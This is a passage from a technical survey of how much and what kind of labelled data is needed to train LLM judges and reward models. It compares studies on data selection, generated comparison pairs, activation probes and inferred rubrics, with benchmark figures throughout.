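The 0.009 lead over the full dataset is much smaller than the differences between mixtures and could be chance. The result is better evidence that about a quarter of the data was enough than that it was better than the full set. This kind of selection reduces training time but not the number of labels needed from GPT-4, because computing the IFD requires GPT-4's critique.

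Hu and colleagues blame the failure of random scaling on flaws in GPT-4's output. Repetition may also have contributed, since every item in a scenario came with the same criteria. They later added reworded and shortened lists of criteria to help users, which raised agreement with human grades from 0.577 to 0.586 on one test set and from 0.569 to 0.581 on the other, without new labels from GPT-4.

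### Saving the teacher's failures for a second stage

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained RISE-Judge, a 32B judge, on 40,000 items. The judging data are all comparisons, and about a fifth of the total is ordinary chat, which helps the model keep its general abilities. Training has two stages:

1. GPT-4o judges each comparison in both orders. If both verdicts match the label, the comparison and GPT-4o's critique go into a set of 20,000 items for SFT.
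2. The comparisons that GPT-4o got wrong, or judged inconsistently, go to the second stage. The judge from the first stage writes six critiques of each, and the researchers form 20,000 pairs of right and wrong critiques for DPO, much as for Con-J.

The second stage thus uses the difficult comparisons that Auto-J's filter threw away, and it accounts for most of the improvement. On RewardBench, the standard chat version of the same model scored 87.0%, compared with 87.7% for SFT alone, 91.8% for DPO alone, and 92.7% for both together. Doubling the DPO data to 40,000 pairs made little difference.

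Yu and colleagues' method used 40,000 items, and the other judges in their table used 80,000 to 900,000, so it needed 4% to 50% as much data, not the 2% to 40% that they report. The saving depended on model size. Their 7B judge needed 73,000 items, almost as many as the 80,000 they list for Con-J, and scored 88.2% against Con-J's 87.1%.

### Testing each dataset with a short training run

One version of FLAMe gives more weight to the training tasks that raise its RewardBench scores. To find these tasks, Vu and colleagues trained a separate copy of a partly trained judge on each of the 102 tasks for 3,000 steps, a procedure they call a tail-patch. They rated each task's effect on each of five RewardBench categories, from −1 for harmful to +2 for helpful.

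The ratings determined how often each task appeared in the final mixture. A task with a high total got a weight of 100,000, plus 30,000 for each category in which it was especially useful. Most others got 3,000. A task with a high total that was especially useful for difficult chat and safety therefore got 160,000, about 53 times the weight of most others. The two best tasks for each of three weak categories got 200,000.

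The judge FLAMe-Opt-RM scored 87.0% on RewardBench after training on 40,000 examples (5,000 steps of 8 examples each). The original FLAMe scored 86.0% after training on 960,000 examples (30,000 steps of 32 each), 24 times as many.

This count excludes the search. The 102 tail-patches took 306,000 training steps, ten times as many as FLAMe. Vu and colleagues point out that the search is needed only once per application and could use a smaller model. However, the search requires all the labelled datasets to exist already.

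Vu and colleagues got a larger effect from an even smaller run. They trained the finished FLAMe for another 50 steps, at 8 examples per step, on four datasets of comparisons. These 400 examples raised its RewardBench score from 86.0% to 87.8% and its accuracy on difficult chat from 66.2% to 75.7%. FLAMe had already trained on all four datasets, so the 400 examples mostly changed the emphasis of its training, and they would hardly have been enough for an untrained model.

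### The case for 680,000 items

In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that judges trained on fewer than 100,000 comparisons generalize poorly to other kinds of evaluation. They trained their judges, SFR-Judge, on 680,000 DPO pairs covering comparisons, single-response grading and classification.

The 680,000 pairs come from at most 476,000 separately labelled items, because 30% of the pairs are derived from the other 70%. Each of the original pairs contains one critique with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict. Half of the derived pairs are copies with the critiques removed, so that the verdict gets more weight in training. In the other half, the judge receives a finished evaluation and has to reconstruct the responses it describes.

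The fairest baseline for SFR-Judge is Skywork-Critic, which was trained only on pairwise comparisons, fewer than 100,000 of them. The 8B versions of both judges start from Llama 3.1. Over seven pairwise benchmarks, SFR-Judge averaged 80.9% and Skywork-Critic 77.5%.

About half of this lead comes from one benchmark, PreferenceBench. The team that built Prometheus 2, an earlier judge, created the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues trained on data similar to Prometheus 2's. Without PreferenceBench, the averages are 78.7% and 76.9%. For the 70B versions, the published averages are 84.3% and 80.0%, but Skywork-Critic's seven scores average 81.9%, so the lead is 2.4 points rather than 4.2.

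The individual results don't all favor the larger dataset either. The 70B Skywork-Critic scored slightly higher than the 70B SFR-Judge on RewardBench, at 93.3% to 92.7%. On long answers to questions, Auto-J matched the 70B SFR-Judge at 75.0%, though Auto-J was trained on only 3,436 comparisons. The larger dataset did make SFR-Judge more versatile, since it can also grade and classify single responses, while Skywork-Critic handles only comparisons.

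The training method mattered at least as much as the amount of data. The untrained 8B model averaged 71.3% on the pairwise benchmarks. SFT alone raised this to 73.2%, and adding DPO raised it to 80.9%. JudgeLM and Themis both used SFT, so their curves may understate how much a judge could improve with the same comparisons.

### How FARE used 2.5 million items

Xu and colleagues assembled FARE's training data, the largest of these datasets used in full to train a judge. About a third of the items are comparisons. In the rest, the judge grades a response, checks an answer with or without a reference answer, or finds the first faulty step in a solution.

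Some 1.4 million items came from existing datasets, mostly from 2024 or later. Where the original annotators had written instructions, Xu and colleagues turned these into criteria for the judge, and otherwise they wrote new ones. They created the remaining 1.1 million items in two ways:

- **Adding errors.** They took correct calls to software tools and inserted mistakes, such as an extra argument, a wrong data type or broken syntax. The correct call and the damaged one form a comparison whose label is known.
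- **Generating and grading.** They took questions with known answers and collected up to 20 responses to each from 12 models. After checking the responses against the answer, they paired right ones with wrong ones.

The second method can produce many comparisons from one question. If 12 of 20 responses are right, pairing each right response with each wrong one can yield 12 × 8 = 96 comparisons. They all depend on the same known answer, so a judge learns much less from them than from 96 comparisons about different questions.

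The datasets supplied verdicts but usually no critiques. Instead of using a teacher model or reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues had the judge write its own critiques and trained it on the successful ones, a method called rejection sampling. Each round has five steps:

1. Take a batch of new items, 50,000 for the 8B judge and 250,000 for the 20B judge.
2. Have the current judge evaluate each item four times.
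3. Keep one randomly chosen output with the right verdict. If all four verdicts are wrong, drop the item.
4. Remove the critique from 40% of the kept outputs for the 8B judge, or 60% for the 20B judge, so that it also learns to give a verdict directly.
5. Train the judge on the kept outputs with SFT, starting with items it got right all four times and ending with those it got right only once.

The next round uses the updated judge. If θₜ stands for the judge's parameters in round t, and Dₜ for the kept inputs x and outputs y, training starts from θₜ and looks for

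θₜ₊₁ = argmax Σ log p(y | x; θ), summed over Dₜ

At these batch sizes, one pass through the data takes about 50 rounds for the 8B judge and 10 for the 20B judge. The critiques stay close to what the judge would write on its own, which avoids the mismatch that a teacher's style can cause. The 8B judge did need a teacher at the start, because Xu and colleagues first trained its base model on a larger model's outputs.

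If the judge gets an item right with probability p, the chance of keeping it is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. If the judge guesses at random on a comparison, that chance is still 94%. The method therefore discards few comparisons, but some of the critiques it keeps will have reached the right verdict by luck. Random guessing is less likely to succeed at finding a faulty step, because there are many possible answers. An item that the judge gets right 10% of the time has only a 34% chance of being kept.

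The order of training also mattered mainly for finding faulty steps. Training the 8B judge on items ordered from easy to hard, rather than randomly, raised its score on that task from 53.4 to 58.0. Its average on comparisons barely changed, from 61.5% to 61.1%.

Xu and colleagues don't report accuracy for smaller versions of the dataset, so FARE doesn't show how much of the data was necessary. They do show that the judge's verdicts depended less and less on the order of the responses during training. For the 8B judge, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were swapped rose from 72.6% to 82.3%.

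### Choosing which pairs to label

Selecting items by difficulty or tail-patches starts from data that are already labeled. Active learning chooses the pairs before anyone labels them, so it can reduce the number of labels needed.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 models answer each request. A scalar reward model predicts a range of plausible scores for each response, and a selection rule picks two responses for a large language model to label. The reward model then trains on the new data before the next batch.

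Suppose three responses have these predicted ranges:

| Response | Lowest plausible score | Highest plausible score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| C | −0.8 | −0.2 |

One existing rule, InfoMax, selects the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. It would select A and B, since the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's chance of winning between 27% and 80%. DeltaUCB, a new rule from Melikidze and colleagues, selects the pair that could have the largest difference in quality. It would select B and C, because B's highest score is 3.6 points above C's lowest, which corresponds to a 97% chance of winning. Their other new rule, DRTS, also favors large differences but adds some randomness.

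The two new rules did best overall, matching or beating methods such as random selection with as little as one sixth of the labelled data. This is surprising, because a label the model can already predict carries little information. Melikidze and colleagues build on an earlier hypothesis that the contrast between two responses matters more than how good either one is.

However, they trained scalar reward models and chat models, not judges that write critiques. It is unclear whether these rules also save labels for such judges. A judge may already get pairs with a large difference right every time, and reinforcement learning then teaches it nothing from those pairs. Saving labels this way also requires 30 models to answer every request.

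Choosing pairs is riskier when the labels come from a biased judge. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* how selection can expose a hidden bias. Suppose a judge overrates long responses in chat and underrates them by the same amount in code. The errors cancel out on an even mix of the two, but if the selection rule picks mostly chat comparisons, a model trained on the labels will learn to prefer long responses.

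Their method combines many labels from a model with a smaller number from people, and estimates human preferences and the judge's bias together. The useful information in a set of comparisons is

I = A − C·D⁻¹·Cᵀ

where A is the apparent information about human preferences, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how far the two overlap. With only one preference and one bias to estimate, this becomes A − C²/D. A set with A = 10, D = 4 and C = 6 looks very informative, but its useful information is only 10 − 36/4 = 1. A set with A = 6, D = 4 and C = 2 has 6 − 4/4 = 5, so it is the better choice. The method also gives priority to errors that would change which responses a model produces.

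On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, this reduced regret by an average of 29.1% compared with a similar method that ignored the overlap when choosing comparisons. Regret here is the loss from acting on the learned preferences instead of people's actual ones. The method needs earlier comparisons with both human and model labels to learn the bias. Du and colleagues warn that if it learns the bias poorly, its advantage can become a disadvantage. Like Melikidze and colleagues, they trained a model that scores responses rather than one that writes critiques.

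### Why the results are hard to compare

These studies count different things and test them in different ways:

| Study | Training items | What the labels cover | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 3,500 to 100,000 | Comparisons, with a score for each response | Its own data, with GPT-4's labels |
| Themis | 800 to 14,010 | Comparisons and single-response grades | Its own test sets, with human grades |
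| RISE-Judge | 40,000 | Comparisons | RewardBench |
| FLAMe-Opt-RM | 40,000 | Comparisons, grades, classification and free text | RewardBench |
| SFR-Judge | 680,000 | Comparisons, grades and classification | 13 benchmarks |
| FARE | 2.5 million | Comparisons, grades, answer checks and step checks | 7 benchmarks |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Varies | Comparisons | Reward model and chat benchmarks |
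| Du and colleagues | Varies | Comparisons | Chatbot Arena |

Much of the difference between judges comes from their base models. The 20B FARE judge scored 64.3% on JudgeBench, and the 70B version of J1, trained on 22,000 comparisons, scored 60.0%. This gap is not clear evidence of a benefit from scale, because FARE's base model had already scored 59.4% before Xu and colleagues trained it.

The number of comparisons needed depends partly on label quality. If labels are right 75% of the time and their errors are random, 100,000 of them carry at most as much information as about 19,000 clean ones. Providing more information with each comparison can also reduce the number needed. With 3,500 training comparisons, the 7B JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 75.9% of the time, and 80.2% when both models were also given a reference answer. That gain was larger than the gain from nearly tripling the data, but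 the two tests were not identical, because GPT-4's labels also changed with the references.

**Similarity between training and test data** can make a small dataset look sufficient. Auto-J scored 74.9% on JudgeLM's test, while a JudgeLM model of the same size scored 80.6% after training on about the same number of comparisons. Only JudgeLM had trained on comparisons from the same source as the test, though the two judges also differ in other ways.

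RISE-Judge's results also depend heavily on the test. On RewardBench, it beat the 32B CompassJudger-1, which was trained on 900,000 items, by 92.7% to 85.2%. On JudgeBench, Xu and colleagues report a consistent accuracy of 46.9% for RISE-Judge and 54.6% for CompassJudger-1. Part of RISE-Judge's training data came from PRM800K, a collection of mathematics solutions that RewardBench also uses. Yu and colleagues checked that no test items were in their training data, but the training data would still have resembled those items in style.

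How broadly a judge has already been trained affects how many comparisons it needs for a new task. Wang and colleagues trained two 8B models on the same 12,500 comparisons of responses based on supplied documents. The model that started from SFR-Judge, which had already been trained broadly as a judge, scored 55.6% on a benchmark for this kind of evaluation, while the one that started from an ordinary chat model scored 45.2%. A builder with only a few thousand comparisons in a specialized field may therefore do better starting from a judge that someone else has already trained broadly.

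Builders can find out whether more labels are worth buying by training on a quarter, a half and all of their comparisons and checking whether accuracy is still rising. However, a small test set could easily miss the gain. In JudgeLM's curve, doubling the training data added between 1 and 1.6 points. For a judge with about 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.8 points on a test of 500 comparisons and 0.6 points on a test of 5,000.

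## Can generated comparisons replace human-labelled ones?

Generated comparisons can replace many human-labelled ones when one response is better for a checkable reason, such as a correct answer. They have been much less useful for matters of taste. The best-known judges trained on generated comparisons score as well on RewardBench as judges trained on human labels, but part of that benchmark was built the same way as their training data.

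### Building a pair with a known winner

A dataset builder who generates both responses can make one worse on purpose, so the label is known without anyone comparing the two.

One way to generate a comparison is to have a model answer the user's request, then write a slightly different request and answer that too. Suppose the user wants a one-paragraph summary of an article and the altered request asks for a list of its main arguments. Both answers may be fluent, but only the first does what the user asked. Zeng and colleagues built part of LLMBar this way. They also checked the pairs by hand, because an altered request too close to the original can produce a second answer just as good as the first.

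For problems with a known answer, developers can sample many solutions and pair one that reaches the answer with one that doesn't, as Xu and colleagues did for FARE. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to questions without a known answer. They trained a judge for responses about images, and treated the most common answer as correct if at least five samples agreed on it. The label is wrong when the model repeats a mistake often enough to make it the most common answer.

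The third way is to damage a good response. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses this method to test judges in several languages, and states that the label is valid only if the change makes the response strictly worse. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses pairs of programs in which one has a deliberate bug, and removes comments that point to the error because a judge could otherwise find the faulty program without reading the code.

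### Self-Taught Evaluators

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a 70B judge without any human preference labels. They started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and real user requests from WildChat:

1. **Select requests.** Another model, Mixtral, sorts the requests by category. The researchers keep 20,582 that it classes as reasoning, because they expect these to be difficult.
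2. **Build pairs.** Mixtral answers each request, alters it and answers the altered version.
3. **Sample judgments.** The current judge evaluates each pair 15 times.
4. **Keep the correct ones.** The researchers keep one random judgment that prefers the answer to the original request. If there is none, they drop the pair for that round.
5. **Retrain.** They fine-tune the original Llama model on the kept judgments with SFT.
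6. **Repeat.** The new judge goes back to step 3, where it can now get some of the dropped pairs right.

In the first round, Mixtral also wrote the judgments, so the judge initially learned from another model. When Llama wrote both the responses and the judgments, the judge scored 81.4% on RewardBench after the first round instead of 83.9%.

After five rounds, the score had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first comes from a leaderboard that also counted some older test sets. Without them, the untrained model scores about 76%, which is the figure used in the table. The table also includes a judge that Wang and colleagues trained in the same way on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human annotations.

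| Judge | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 97.6% | 58.9% | 69.2% | 78.5% | 76.1% |
| Generated pairs, one round | 98.3% | 69.0% | 85.7% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| Generated pairs, five rounds | 96.6% | 84.2% | 91.5% | 81.0% | 88.3% |
| Human labels, four rounds | 94.1% | 77.2% | 91.6% | 85.1% | 87.0% |

About half of the gain came from difficult chat. According to the breakdown by Lambert and colleagues, 226 of the 456 pairs in that category come from the parts of LLMBar where the losing response answers a similar request instead of the one given. The judge had therefore been trained on the same kind of pair. Difficult chat also accounts for its whole lead over the judge trained on human labels. On the other three categories, the judge trained on human labels averages 90.3% and the one trained on generated comparisons averages 89.7%.

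The gains were smaller on other tests. Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and consistent accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 comparisons rose from 56.5% to 60.6%.

### Which source of pairs worked best

Wang and colleagues also trained judges for one round on different sources:

| Source of pairs | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, human labels | 55.4% | 87.0% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
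| School mathematics, known answers | 58.8% | 79.4% | 83.0% | 79.3% |
| Coding requests, altered | 55.9% | 85.3% | 79.7% | 79.4% |
| Reasoning requests, altered | 70.6% | 84.2% | 81.6% | 83.5% |

Safety data helped most with safety and mathematics data with reasoning, but training on any source raised the overall score above the untrained model's. The coding pairs also used altered requests, yet training on them slightly lowered the judge's score on difficult chat, from 58.9% to 55.9%. Similar construction alone therefore cannot explain the large gain from reasoning requests.

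Asking a model directly for a bad answer worked less well than altering the request, averaging 80.7% against 83.8%. An earlier finding by Zeng and colleagues probably explains the gap. When they asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but were wrong, most were either correct or obviously wrong.

Mixing generated pairs with HelpSteer2 in various proportions gave averages between 83.3% and 85.8%, with no clear pattern. HelpSteer2 alone gave 85.6%, so adding generated pairs to its 10,000 human annotations hardly helped.

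### When the losing answer is not worse

One published training example shows how an altered request can fail. The user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both responses use the same formula and answer 35%, but one labels the result a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase. The judge gives both full marks for accuracy, then prefers the response that uses "difference", although "increase" is the more exact name for the calculation. Training on this judgment teaches the judge to make up a reason for its preference.

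Sampling 15 judgments does little to remove mislabelled pairs because, as with FARE's four samples, one judgment that matches the label is enough to keep a pair. Even if the judge agrees with a plainly wrong label only 10% of the time, the pair still has a 79% chance of being kept. Lin and colleagues used a stricter filter, keeping a pair only if the judge agreed with the label in both orders of the responses.

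### EvalPlanner: plan first, then judge

Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, reused many of these pairs for EvalPlanner but changed what the judge writes. It first writes a plan z for evaluating responses to the request x, before taking the responses into account. It then carries out the plan on responses a and b, which gives an execution e, and ends with a verdict y. The probability of a verdict is

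p(y | x, a, b) = Σ p(z | x) · p(e | z, x, a, b) · p(y | e, z, x, a, b)

summed over all plans and executions.

In one example, the user describes a pub called The Phoenix and asks for only its name and type. The plan is to check that a response gives both correctly and adds nothing else. Response A also lists the location and price range, so B is judged better.

The training data consist of 17,588 pairs from WildChat, built with altered requests, and 4,141 from mathematics problems with known answers. For each pair, the model writes five plans and carries out each one eight times, four in each order of the responses. The researchers sort the 40 outputs by whether the verdict is correct. They train the model briefly with SFT on correct outputs, then with DPO on both correct and incorrect ones. They then repeat DPO on new pairs, using plans and executions from the updated judge.

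Saha and colleagues aim to improve both plans and executions, but in their formula for DPO pairs, the right and wrong outputs share the same plan. The plan's probability therefore cancels out of the DPO loss, so the loss directly trains only the execution and the verdict.

The table shows RewardBench accuracy for the version based on Llama-3.1-70B.

| Generated pairs | Rounds of DPO | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
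| None | None | 84.0% |
| 2,500, mathematics only | 1 | 90.5% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 92.3% |
| 22,000 | 1 | 92.5% |
| 22,000 | 2 | 93.9% |

With one round of DPO, training on more than four times as many pairs raised the score by only 0.2 points. A second round with fresh outputs raised it by 1.4 points. Sampling more outputs from the same pairs also helped. With the 2,500 mathematics pairs, the score rose from 88.8% with three plans and four executions of each to 90.5% with five plans and eight executions.

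DPO accounted for most of the gain in that smaller experiment. SFT on verdicts alone scored 86.2%, SFT with plans scored 86.8%, and adding DPO raised the score to 90.5%. With SFT, judges that wrote free-form plans scored higher than those that listed criteria (83.9%) or questions to verify (84.8%).

High RewardBench scores did not always carry over to JudgeBench. The EvalPlanner in the table had a consistent accuracy of 50.9% on JudgeBench, compared with 50.3% for its untrained base model. A version based on Llama-3.3-70B improved more, from 48.6% to 56.6%. Saha and colleagues also tested a version of the Self-Taught Evaluator that scored 90.0% on RewardBench but only 48.3% on JudgeBench.

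### Spreading a few human labels over many pairs

If no way of constructing a pair gives the right label, a builder can collect a few human labels and extend them to other pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, August 2026) does this with a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing text.

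They start with up to 500 labelled pairs. For each response, they run the model on the request and response together and record the activations h at the last token, from layers just past the middle of the model. They then fit

f(h) = σ(w·h + b)

so that f is high for preferred responses and low for rejected ones. Finally, they apply the probe to up to 50,000 unlabelled pairs and mark the response with the higher value as the winner. Fitting the probe takes less than a minute on one GPU.

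The probe's labels are noisy. They matched the original labels for 58% to 62% of pairs in HH-RLHF, where human annotators agree with each other about 63% of the time, and for 75% to 80% in Nectar, an easier dataset. Prompting the same model to judge the pairs was sometimes more accurate. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, got 85.0% of Nectar pairs right when prompted, against 77.7% for its probe. On HH-RLHF, the prompted model was near chance at 51.2%, while the probe reached 58.2%.

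Galatolo and Beloucif used the labels to train models that write responses, not judges, so the benefit for a judge is still unknown. They compared models trained with DPO on the probe's labels to models trained directly on human labels from HH-RLHF. When each method had 500 human labels, the probe's labels produced the better model for four of five base models. They still did so for four of five when the direct method had 1,000 human labels, but for none when it had 2,500. Using the probe therefore made 500 human labels roughly as useful as 1,000 to 2,500 used directly.

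The paper also reports much larger reductions in the labelled data needed with IPO, a variant of DPO that is less sensitive to noisy labels. Some IPO models matched models trained on 50,000 original labels. But on two of the three datasets, IPO models trained on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels for every base model. The IPO results are therefore weak evidence that the probe's labels were good.

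A probe can also serve as the judge itself. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a model two versions of a prompt containing the same two texts, one ending by naming the first text as better and the other by naming the second. They trained a probe on the difference between the model's activations for the two versions. With 5,000 labelled examples, probes on Gemma 2 models beat fine-tuned versions of the same models on both text quality and common-sense reasoning. Such a judge takes little compute to train but writes no critique, and Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake it when there are enough labels.

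### Are constructed errors like real ones?

A constructed error can be too easy to find. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the original response describes a downtown skyline with glass towers of 40 to 50 stories. The damaged response describes a quiet suburb of colonial buildings, 10 to 15 stories high, whose brick walls "absorb the evening moonlight". A judge could reject the damaged response without looking at the picture. For short answers, Lin and colleagues avoided simply changing the answer, because the result was often obviously wrong.

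The range of errors in the generated comparisons also matters. Their method raised an 11B judge from 38.3% to 53.8% on one benchmark of image tasks, but only from 31.7% to 32.9% on the safety part of another. Changing details in a caption is unlikely to teach a judge when a model should refuse.

Realistic errors may not be enough either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on multiplication problems with inserted errors, which covered 95% to 99% of the mistakes the models made themselves. The models still did not correct their own mistakes after this training. Judging two finished responses is a different task, so this result is only indirect evidence about judges.

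### Matters of taste

Comparisons based on known answers are available mainly for mathematics and code. Comparisons based on altered requests can be generated for any kind of writing, but they train a judge to detect when a poem is on the wrong subject rather than when it is dull.

Whitehouse and colleagues report results for the two abilities separately. Their benchmark has one part based on human votes from Chatbot Arena and another based on questions with checkable answers. Both trained judges in the table learned from EvalPlanner's generated pairs.

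| Judge | Human votes | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 65.6% | 70.2% |
| J1 70B | 66.3% | 72.9% |

Training on generated pairs made the 70B judges better at recognizing correct answers but barely changed their agreement with human votes. The 8B version of J1 improved by about four points on both measures, so generated pairs can bring a weak judge closer to people's preferences. The Self-Taught Evaluator had similarly uneven results on MT-Bench, where its agreement with people rose from 73.8% to 81.8% on coding but fell from 70.0% to 68.5% on writing and from 78.8% to 75.2% on role-play.

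Even human-labelled data may teach little about taste if most of its pairs differ in correctness. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested judges on pairs of creative and other writing after removing differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length. Scalar reward models were right only 52.7% of the time. Making such a test takes considerable human work. For *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), 11 professional evaluators trained for eight hours before scoring the responses, and a pair counted only if at least two of three evaluators agreed.

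Human votes help when they cover the kind of text being judged. In *LitBench* (2025), reward models trained on Reddit users' preferences between stories beat prompted judges, though they disagreed with people on about 40% of pairs of newly generated stories.

A builder can reserve human labels for the pairs where other labels are unreliable. *VA-Judger* (2026), which covers video clips with sound, used Gemini's verdicts for easier pairs. On 200 pairs in which the two clips were similar in quality, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people only 60% of the time, so annotators labelled all 9,146 hard pairs and marked the criteria behind each choice. Gemini wrote the critiques, but the researchers kept only the 4,436 that matched both the human choice and the marked criteria.

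## Can written criteria replace training?

Written criteria can replace judge training when the judge is a capable model and can check the reason one response is better. They help a weak judge much less, and the evidence on matters of taste is limited.

One can use a small set of comparisons to infer which criteria the labels follow, then put those criteria in the judge's prompt without changing its weights. These criteria come from the labels, unlike scenario criteria, which researchers write by hand. Early versions of Auto-J learned during training to paraphrase the criteria in their input, but a judge that isn't trained cannot learn to do this.

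### How Auto-Rubric finds criteria

The best-known method appeared in October 2025 as Auto-Rubric. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, use one open model, Qwen3-32B, for all the writing:

1. **Propose.** The model sees a request, two responses and the label, and writes criteria that would explain the label.
2. **Check.** It judges the same comparison with those criteria.
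3. **Revise.** If the verdict is wrong, it receives feedback on the error and rewrites the criteria, up to ten times.
4. **Select.** After every ten comparisons, an algorithm picks a compact, varied set from the old and new criteria.
5. **Organize.** When new batches add little, the model groups the selected criteria under five headings with specific checks.

On HelpSteer3-Preference, the first drafts of the criteria reproduced the human label for 86.1% of comparisons, and the revised criteria did so for 95.8%. This is weak evidence that the criteria are good, because the model had the label when it wrote them. For example, in a comparison of two recipes, a criterion that requires sweet soy sauce could reproduce the label but be useless for any other request.

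For the selection step, an embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions. The algorithm then looks for a set with a high coding rate, which measures how much space the vectors span:

C = ½ log det( I + EᵀE / (ε²n) )

E has one column for each of the n criteria, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance, here 0.5. EᵀE contains the similarity of every pair of criteria. The determinant is large when the vectors point in different directions and small when they overlap. With vectors of length 1 and natural logarithms, the formula gives these values:

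| Set of criteria | Coding rate |
|---|---|
| One criterion | 0.80 |
| Two criteria with a similarity of 0.9 | 0.88 |
| Two unrelated criteria | 1.10 |
| Two unrelated criteria and a copy of one of them | 1.07 |

A near-duplicate criterion adds little to the rate, and an exact copy can lower it because n in the denominator grows. At each step, the algorithm adds the criterion that raises the rate most, and it stops when the gain falls below 0.002.

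With HelpSteer3, the gain turned negative in the sixth batch, and the process stopped after the seventh. It had used 70 comparisons, or 1.5% of the source data, and selected about 60 criteria. By then, new criteria had begun to resemble old ones. More comparisons might still have changed the judge's accuracy, which the stopping rule does not measure.

The five final headings are factual accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, full coverage, and fidelity to tone and context. Each has four checks. One check favors responses that state their assumptions or ask for clarification over those that invent missing details.

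### What the criteria added

The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench for the same judges with and without the HelpSteer3 criteria.

| Judge | Without criteria | With criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.3% | 88.9% |
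| Qwen3-235B | 87.0% | 89.3% |

Every average rose, by 1.6 to 4 points, although Qwen3-14B's score on RM-Bench fell from 87.7% to 83.2%. Qwen3-8B gained 6.5 points on RewardBench 2, from 74.4% to 80.9%, but only 0.6 points on RewardBench.

About half of Auto-Rubric's benefit seems to come from having any criteria of this kind. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-32B scored 75.6% without criteria, 79.1% with criteria picked at random from the pool, and 82.3% with the full method. Inverse Constitutional AI, an older method that also infers principles from preferences, came within 0.2 points of Auto-Rubric's average with Qwen3-8B and was a point ahead with Qwen3-14B, but fell 2.7 points behind with Qwen3-32B. Simply putting five labelled comparisons in the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's average to 79.3%.

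Xie and colleagues describe a 370,000-fold reduction in data, from the 26 million comparisons used to train Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model that averaged 82.0%, to their own 70. But Qwen3-8B already averaged 81.8% without any criteria, so the 70 comparisons account for only 2.8 points of the judge's average. The prompted judge also benefited from majority votes over five or ten outputs on three of the four benchmarks.

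With another base model, Llama-3.1-8B, however, written criteria replaced very little of what training could do. They raised the prompted model only to 61.8%, while a scalar reward model from the same Skywork series, built on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 90.9%, higher than any judge in the table.

### Writing new criteria for every comparison

A fixed list cannot anticipate everything that might separate two responses. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, therefore use labels to improve a general guideline for writing criteria. For each comparison, the judge lists the main differences between the responses, writes criteria about them with weights wₖ, and gives each criterion a score vₖ from −2 to 2. Positive scores favor the first response. A program then computes the result:

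s = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose the first response is slightly more accurate (weight 5, score 1), much less clear (weight 3, score −2) and equally concise (weight 2, score 0). Then s = (5 − 6 + 0) / 10 = −0.1, so the second response narrowly wins. Anyone who disagrees can see which weight or score to dispute.

Improving the guideline takes far more computation than Auto-Rubric does. In each round, a second model edits the guideline to produce 32 versions, and the judge applies each one to about 2,000 human-labeled comparisons, for a total of about 64,000 judgments. The four best versions go on to the next round. The judge needs no training, but Jia and colleagues train the model that edits the guideline.

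They also compared their system with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the scalar reward model trained on 26 million comparisons. Both used Qwen3-8B as the base model.

| Benchmark | Scalar reward model | Open Rubric System |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 82.6% | 92.4% |
| JudgeBench | 73.4% | 89.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 78.2% | 75.1% |
| Human preferences in Chinese | 76.4% | 73.5% |
| Average | 77.6% | 82.6% |

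The system's five-point lead comes entirely from RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where one response is usually verifiably wrong. The scalar model was 2.9 points better on human preferences. Part of the RM-Bench lead comes from the base model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 86.9% there without criteria in the Auto-Rubric experiments.

With the much larger Qwen3-235B as the judge, the system averaged 89.4%. The labels clearly helped here, as improving the researchers' original guideline raised the score from 85.4% to 90.7% on RewardBench 2 and from 74.6% to 82.3% on the Chinese preferences.

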